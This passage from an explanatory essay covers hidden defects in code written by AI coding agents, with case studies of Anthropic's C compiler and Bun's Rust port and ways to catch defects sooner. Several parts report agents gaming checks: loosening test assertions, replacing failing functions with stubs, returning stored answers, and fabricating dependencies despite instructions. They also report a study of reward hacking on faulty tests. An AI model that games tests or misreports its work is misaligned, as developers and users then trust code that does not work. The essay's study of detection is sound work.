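Without the reader, the team accepts three times as many defects, yet the average lag falls by almost two-thirds. The average falls because the extra defects are easy ones that surface quickly, although no individual defect surfaces any sooner. A team that tracks only the average lag could conclude that it lost nothing by giving up review.

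The result reverses if reviewers mostly catch defects that would otherwise take a long time to surface. Reviewers can find these by reading the code, without anyone triggering the fault. For example, a reviewer can see that the shop's invoice page never checks who opens it, although ordinary use might not expose that for years. Whether less reading raises or lowers the average lag therefore depends on which defects reviewers used to catch, which probably differs between teams.

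Delegation can also lengthen the lag of an individual defect, by lowering one of the quantities in the model.

If nobody understands the code, people are less likely to recognise a wrong result. A programmer who wrote the discount rule might see $480 for 120 clips and know at once that it was wrong, while a colleague who had never read the rule would probably accept it. If the chance that someone notices the error drops from 10% to 2%, a 10-day lag becomes 50 days.

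When an agent loosens a test's assertion, it removes what may be the quickest way to find the defect, and the team has to rely on customers to report it. A good test triggers the fault every time it runs, and a failing test is hard to miss.

Dropped requirements often concern behaviour that people rarely use, so few runs trigger the defect. If the share of runs that trigger it falls to a tenth of its earlier value, and the chance that someone notices it when it occurs falls to a fifth, the two effects multiply and a 10-day lag before discovery becomes 500 days.

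### What the repository data can show

In the available records, fixes come early. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged pull requests for 30 days and found that half the fixes in that time came within the first week, for both agents' and people's pull requests. The fix rate was higher for agents' pull requests from the first day. Xia and Miller also found that fixes accumulated fastest in the first few weeks for both groups.

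This could mean that most defects surface quickly, but a short study would give the same result if many surfaced slowly. For example, one project might have 100 quick defects with an average lag of 10 days, and another might have the same 100 plus 100 slow ones with an average lag of 1,000 days.

| | 100 quick defects | 100 quick and 100 slow defects |
|---|---|---|
| Found by day 7 | 50 | 51 |
| Found by day 30 | 95 | 98 |
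| First week's share of the 30-day total | 53% | 52% |
| Still hidden after 13 months | 0 | 67 |

After 30 days, the two projects look almost the same, and both match the pattern in the real data. Xia and Miller's 13-month study could detect some of the slow defects, but only code merged near its start was observed for all 13 months. Fixes may also cluster early because developers are still working on the same files.

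The data are more useful for comparing agents with people. If agents' defects took longer to surface, the gap in fix rates between agents' and people's code should widen as the code ages. Xia and Miller compared the first 21 days with the later period and found no statistically distinguishable change in the gap. This is some evidence against agents' defects taking longer to surface, though the data cover about a year at most and include only defects that somebody fixed.

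None of the repository studies discussed so far, including these two, relates discovery lag to task size. The closest finding is that pull requests with more commits have higher odds of a fix, but that concerns how often fixes occur, not how late. Whether defects from larger delegated tasks stay hidden longer is therefore an open question. To answer it, researchers would need to follow tasks of different sizes for several years and record when someone first recognised each defect. They would also need to know how much people used each program, because the same fault surfaces sooner in a heavily used one.

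### Anthropic's C compiler

Two very large delegated jobs from 2026 show how hard it is to get that information even for well-known projects. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. They produced about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions costing just under $20,000. He specified some of the design, then left the agents to choose their own tasks in an endless loop.

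With no one supervising each change, Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. The agents used established test suites for C compilers and tried to build real programs such as the database SQLite. To find faults that appeared only when compiling the Linux kernel, he had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler compile the rest. If the finished kernel failed, the fault was probably in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down by giving more of those files to GCC. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

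The compiler passed 99% of most test suites and could build a working Linux kernel. Carlini listed known limitations, including inefficient output and an unreliable assembler and linker (the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program). Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, even after he added stricter automatic checks.

Willison (2026) dates Carlini's account to 5 February. By 22 February, Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, had published a review of the code. Willison describes him as generally impressed.

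In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues later used held-out tests to show that the compiler accepts many invalid programs, a weakness that isn't on Carlini's list. They tested a version with 186,000 lines, so either the code had grown or they counted it differently. Building SQLite or Linux would probably not reveal this weakness, because their code is valid. A programmer who makes a mistake would trigger it but might not notice, because the compiler produces a program instead of an error message.

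It is unclear when someone first recognised the problem, and therefore how long it went undiscovered. Carlini built the compiler to test what the model could do and says it can't yet replace an ordinary one, so probably few people rely on it every day. Even a fault that affects one program in a thousand could therefore stay hidden for a long time, and a short list of reported defects is weak evidence of how many there are.

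### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs outside a browser. Its developers wrote it mostly in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and memory management mistakes caused crashes and leaks. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026, Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate the code into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes.

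*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 8 July 2026) describes a port that began on 3 May, reached Bun's main code on 14 May and cost about $165,000. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and the final change added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner read many of them himself, but reading them all at 500 lines an hour would have taken one person about a working year.

Tests and reviews by other agents did most of the checking. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version, and on one Linux system they made almost 1.4 million individual checks. At least two other agents reviewed each change, with instructions to find faults. One of them noticed that code that had compiled without an error would free a piece of memory while a library was still using it.

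The agents also took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with stubs. He was watching the output, noticed the stubs and changed the instructions. He says the problem stopped within hours.

By 8 July, the team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Sumner explains four of them.

| What went wrong | What triggered it |
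|---|---|
| Live updating of a web page failed with an error | Certain React projects, and only in the release version of Bun |
| Bun crashed while reading text | A particular text encoding with an odd number of bytes |
| Bun crashed while looking up files | A project with a very large number of filenames |
| An extra "r" appeared after a package's name | Running an interactive update command |

The web page fault came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every version of the program, but Rust leaves the code inside `debug_assert!` out of the release version, and here that code included a necessary step. Developers who tried the feature in the debug version would have seen nothing wrong.

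The filename crash began when an agent set the size of a block of memory to a placeholder value of 64 instead of 2,048. The agent noted in a comment that a later phase would supply the right value, but none did, and the comment was easy to miss in a change of a million lines. The placeholder cut the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272. This lower limit also made it much easier to trigger an older defect, which had been latent in the Zig code before the port and which the agents had copied faithfully.

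Nineteen faults in a million lines is a low number, but the count covers only the first 55 days after the merge, so none of the lags could be longer than that. All four faults in the table also had effects users could see. A fault that made the port return slightly wrong data without an error would take longer to discover.

Many people were already running the new version indirectly by then, because Anthropic's Claude Code had used it since 17 June. But people who ran their own programs on Bun had only a preview until the first stable release on 20 August, according to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026). Many of them therefore first ran the new code at least 98 days after the merge, so a fault they found on their first day would have a lag at least that long, even if it was easy to find.

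Later releases fixed many more problems, but it is unclear how many came from the port. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 give a total of 202 fixed issues, and on 10 October Sumner (2026) reported another 166 in *Bun v1.4.3*. These totals can include old bugs and faults in new features. One fix in version 1.4.1 corrected a figure for how much data was waiting to be sent, which had always been 0. Because 0 is a plausible value, programs could have used it for a long time without anyone noticing, but the notes don't show when the fault began.

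In May, Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* (in Dutch) reported critics' claims that the port had changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass, as well as claims that users were finding bugs absent from the Zig version. Sumner says the port skipped or deleted no tests, but that doesn't rule out edits. Some edits would have been reasonable. For example, one test failed because it expected an error when Bun read 25,000 nested tables, but the Rust version could read them all. Someone would have to check each changed test to settle the dispute.

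Bun's port from Zig to Rust also removed old defects. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, tested a memory leak that had pushed the Zig version past 900 MB after about 96 repetitions. The Rust version stayed near 118 MB through 4,096 repetitions. A short test of the Zig version would have missed the leak, because the program fails only after running for a while. Prisma has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a service built on the Rust version, but the test it describes is repeatable.

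Bun has delegated more work since the port. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a critical post from August, Piirainen counts 15,800 commits by Bun's bot in a month, 790 by Sumner, and more than 5,000 open pull requests. He quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Some of the open requests may repair defects that an agent has found but no person has looked at. Those defects count as discovered if an agent's report is enough, but not if someone responsible for the code has to read the report first.

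## Ways to find hidden defects sooner

Training agents differently may reduce shortcuts, but a team using a finished model needs ways to find the defects they cause. The team can look for defects while the agent is working or before anyone accepts the result, and make any that remain easier to notice once the software is in use.

### Letting the agent report a problem

An agent has often noticed a fault, such as a test that contradicts the task, before it takes a shortcut. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether agents would report such faults if given an official way to do so. Eight models worked on the nine EvilGenie problems with faulty tests. Some runs included a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer, some included a written policy against hard-coding and editing the tests, and some included both. Each condition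 had 360 runs, with five attempts by each model at each problem.

| What the agent had | Runs with a shortcut | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | – |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% | – |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| The policy | 9.7% | – |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models took no shortcuts. The other two, both Gemini models, still took some. Cost and the number of problems solved did not detectably change.

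Of the 154 reports, 153 correctly named the fault in the test. An AI monitor that read the agents' visible reasoning and code comments found the fault in 275 of the 720 runs with the tool, and the reports revealed it in another 73. Agents could always have mentioned the problem in their submitted code, but did so in only 11.8% of all runs.

The tool came with instructions that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the experiment can't separate the tool's effect from the instructions' effect. The experiment also covered only nine contest problems and left out models that rarely took shortcuts to begin with.

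A reporting tool is useful when a bad test or an impossible request would otherwise lead an agent to take a shortcut, provided somebody reads the reports. It does little about honest mistakes or forgotten requirements, because the agent doesn't know it has anything to report.

Instructions alone are less dependable. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that replaced missing software components with their own stand-ins. Telling them not to do this made it less common, but some did it anyway just after quoting the instruction.

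### Tests and checks at acceptance

Held-out tests that combine features can expose special-cased code and parts that don't work together. They should use the program the way a customer would, because agents often test something easier. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reports that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent skipped a relevant check of what the user would do, or tested a helper function or stand-in instead. In one example, an internal routine passed the agent's test while the live service still used the old code.

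Someone has to write these tests and keep them where the agent can't read them. If the agent learns which input failed, it can add a special case for it, so the team will need new tests from time to time. The tests also miss any combination their author didn't think of.

The most direct way to find a requirement that an agent skipped without saying so is to check each requirement in the original request, and agents can do some of this work. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the specifications of 30 features from real Python projects into 291 requirements. For each requirement, a model wrote a version of the code that broke it but still passed the project's tests. Four agents then wrote checks, and the researchers ran these checks on the broken version and on correct ones.

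The agents caught the broken version for 65–82% of the requirements, but for 15–27% their checks also rejected correct code. Checking a requirement cost $0.43 to $1.79 on average. At those rates, a team would pay $4 to $18 to check a feature with ten requirements and get about two false alarms.

The agents could see a correct version of the code while they wrote these checks, but a team examining an agent's work has only that work, which may be faulty. When the researchers showed the agents the broken version instead, Claude Opus 5's detection rate fell from 66% to 33% on the same 100 requirements, and GLM-5.3's fell from 75% to 44%. When a check rejected the code, both models tended to conclude that the check was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught nearly as many faults as before but raised many more false alarms.

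Writing the checks before the agent writes the code is therefore probably better, though the experiment didn't test this. The method also misses implied requirements, because the list contains only those stated in the request.

A project can require a person to separately approve any edit to an existing test. This can expose loosened assertions, deleted tests and rewritten expected values, but not special-cased code that leaves the tests unchanged. Many of the edits will be harmless. In the four main conditions of Gomez's experiment, agents edited the test files in 95 runs and submitted correct code in 70 of them. The tests in that experiment were faulty, so the proportion of harmless edits may be lower in an ordinary project.

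A team could reduce the work by letting agents add tests freely and requiring approval only when an agent changes or removes an existing assertion. The reviewer can then use mutation testing to check whether the edited test catches fewer planted faults.

Smaller tasks give people less to read at once. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that the size and number of AI-assisted pull requests add to reviewers' workload, though it didn't measure how many defects reviewers found. If someone at the cable-clip shop checks the discount rule before the agent builds the spreadsheet upload on top of it, a pricing fault won't carry over into the upload. Smaller tasks also mean more reviews, and a reviewer who sees one piece at a time may miss faults that appear only when the pieces are combined, so the shop would still need to test the whole program.

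### Review by other agents

A team without enough human reviewers can ask an agent to review the code. In Vagabond Research's test, models reviewing their own code caught 13% of the serious deployment failures on average, but the rate varied widely. One program made every client wait the same amount of time before retrying a failed request, so thousands of clients could retry at once. Codex-5.3 caught this in 63% of its reviews and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4%. Four of the five models never noticed that running a second copy of the job scheduler would make every job run twice.

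One author ran this test on ten failures chosen because they are subtle, and each model reviewed its own code in the session where it wrote it. The 13% is therefore not an estimate of how many defects self-review finds in general.

Having a model review its own work in a new session may not help much. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude, only ten of which were code. Claude's F1 score for finding the errors was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could be due to chance. A new-session Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, while two new-session Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

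A reviewer can also break correct code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 contest problems, and another read them without running them and submitted the final versions. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude Opus 4.7's programs, it fixed three and broke 13. Claude's reviews raised GPT-5.5's pass rate from 71.6% to 89.7%. However, Claude passed 91.4% without a reviewer, at about half the cost of the pair, so a team with access to both models would have done better on these problems by using Claude alone.

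In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let a separate reviewer run a coding agent's program but not change it. On two coding benchmarks, this raised the average share of tasks solved by 3.9 to 9.5 percentage points and cost at most 25% more. Rejecting the agent's first submission and telling it to keep working added 2.1 to 6.2 points but cost about 50–75% more. In one task, an agent translated a COBOL program into Python, and its own checks passed. The reviewer tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign the original would have left out. The agent then fixed the error.

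*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on real latent defects. It contains 174 past pull requests, each linked to a bug that the project later had to fix. The best AI reviewers found about a third of these bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, even though 78.0% of its comments were useful. A team that judges an AI reviewer by how sensible its comments sound could therefore greatly overestimate how many defects it finds.

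The true detection rate could be higher or lower than a third. The researchers used `git blame` to link bugs to pull requests, so some of those pull requests may not have introduced the bug. They also left out bugs that a model judged impossible to see from the code, which makes the test easier. The two best reviewers ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and newer models may do better.

A reviewer also needs to know the rules the code should follow. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in small functions and found that AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of them, depending on how specialised the broken rule was. One function estimated a rate using the wrong method, but in all five reviews the AI complained about the order of the data instead and declared the code correct. Giving the reviewer the original request should help it catch violations of rules that the request states.

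Lawson argues in *You can just choose how many bugs you want now* that agents have made finding bugs almost effortless, while fixing them still takes work and judgement. A fix can introduce another bug or make the code harder to understand, so a team in effect chooses how many bugs to live with. The experiments support only part of this argument. An agent can easily list many bugs, but the list may omit a serious one, such as a bug that charges customers twice.

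Lawson's claims about what happens after the list arrives are better supported. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), two Claude models received GitHub Copilot's review comments on five pull requests with no defects, and each made unnecessary edits in 12 of 15 runs. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that adopted suggestions from AI reviewers were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted suggestions from people. *Level Up!* also found that developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests.

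### Watching the program in use

Gradual release means giving a new version to a small share of users first. It limits the damage from obvious failures but delays the discovery of quiet ones. The shop's missing discount, which made ten prices a day wrong, took 10 days to find on average, after about 100 wrong prices. If only a tenth of customers get the new version, the fault takes 100 days to find on average, still after about 100 wrong prices. A one-week trial with that tenth would have only about a 7% chance of revealing it.

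The gradual release does help if the shop needs time to respond. If the shop makes the repair one day after the first complaint, that delay adds ten more wrong prices under a full release and one under the gradual release.

Monitoring helps more with quiet faults because it makes each failure easier to notice. A separate program that recalculates every price from the owner's price list can raise an alarm at the first wrong one, but someone has to write that program correctly and keep its prices up to date. Another alarm could look for identical orders from the same customer. This would expose the missing check for repeated orders, but it would also go off when a customer really wanted the same order twice. Neither alarm would catch a fault that nobody had thought to look for.

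Scheduled re-examination can find defects that ordinary use might not reveal for decades, because it doesn't depend on customers triggering the fault. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a related practice in a 717,000-line program. After a large redesign, an agent compared the code with a fixed specification 17 times and made 116 corrections. Each comparison took 7 to 45 minutes, and the corrections took another 15 to 60.

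The first three comparisons led to 10, 12 and 9 corrections, and the fourth led to 21, so one or two passes may not find most of the faults. But this was a single project, the comparisons were part of the original work, and the count doesn't show how many corrections removed real defects.

Repeating the same open-ended question may not help if the model misses the problem every time, as four models did with the job scheduler. The shop should also re-examine its code before using it in a new way. Before adding a second server, for example, it could ask an agent what would happen if two copies of the program ran at once.

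### Three faults in one change

Suppose an agent delivers the shop's spreadsheet upload with three faults. The pricing function returns stored answers for 50 and 200 clips and charges the list price for everything else. The agent also changed the test for 120 clips from `== 432.00` to `> 0` and left out the check for repeated orders. The existing tests, which price 10, 50, 120 and 200 clips and upload one order for 10 clips, all pass.

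| Measure | Stored prices | Loosened assertion | Missing check for repeated orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for reporting problems | Unlikely, because the original tests were correct | Unlikely | Only if the agent knows about the gap |
| Held-out test that uploads an order for 120 clips twice | Found: $480 instead of $432 | Missed | Found: two orders instead of one |
| Check of each stated requirement | Found if the check uses a discounted quantity other than 50 or 200 | Missed | Found |
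| Approval for test changes | Found if the reviewer asks why $432 has gone | Found | Missed |
| Review by another agent | Likely, because the stored prices are visible | Likely if it sees the old test | Unlikely without the original request |
| Alarms for wrong prices and repeated orders | Found at the first wrong price | Missed | Found at the first repeated upload |

No measure that only runs the program can detect the loosened assertion, because loosening it doesn't change what the program does. The loosened assertion will remain even if the held-out test leads a programmer to correct the discount. The held-out test and the approval rule together cover all three faults.

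Checks based on written requirements would not reveal that anyone can open a customer's invoice if nobody wrote down who should have access. An open-ended review by a person or another agent has a better chance of finding this defect.
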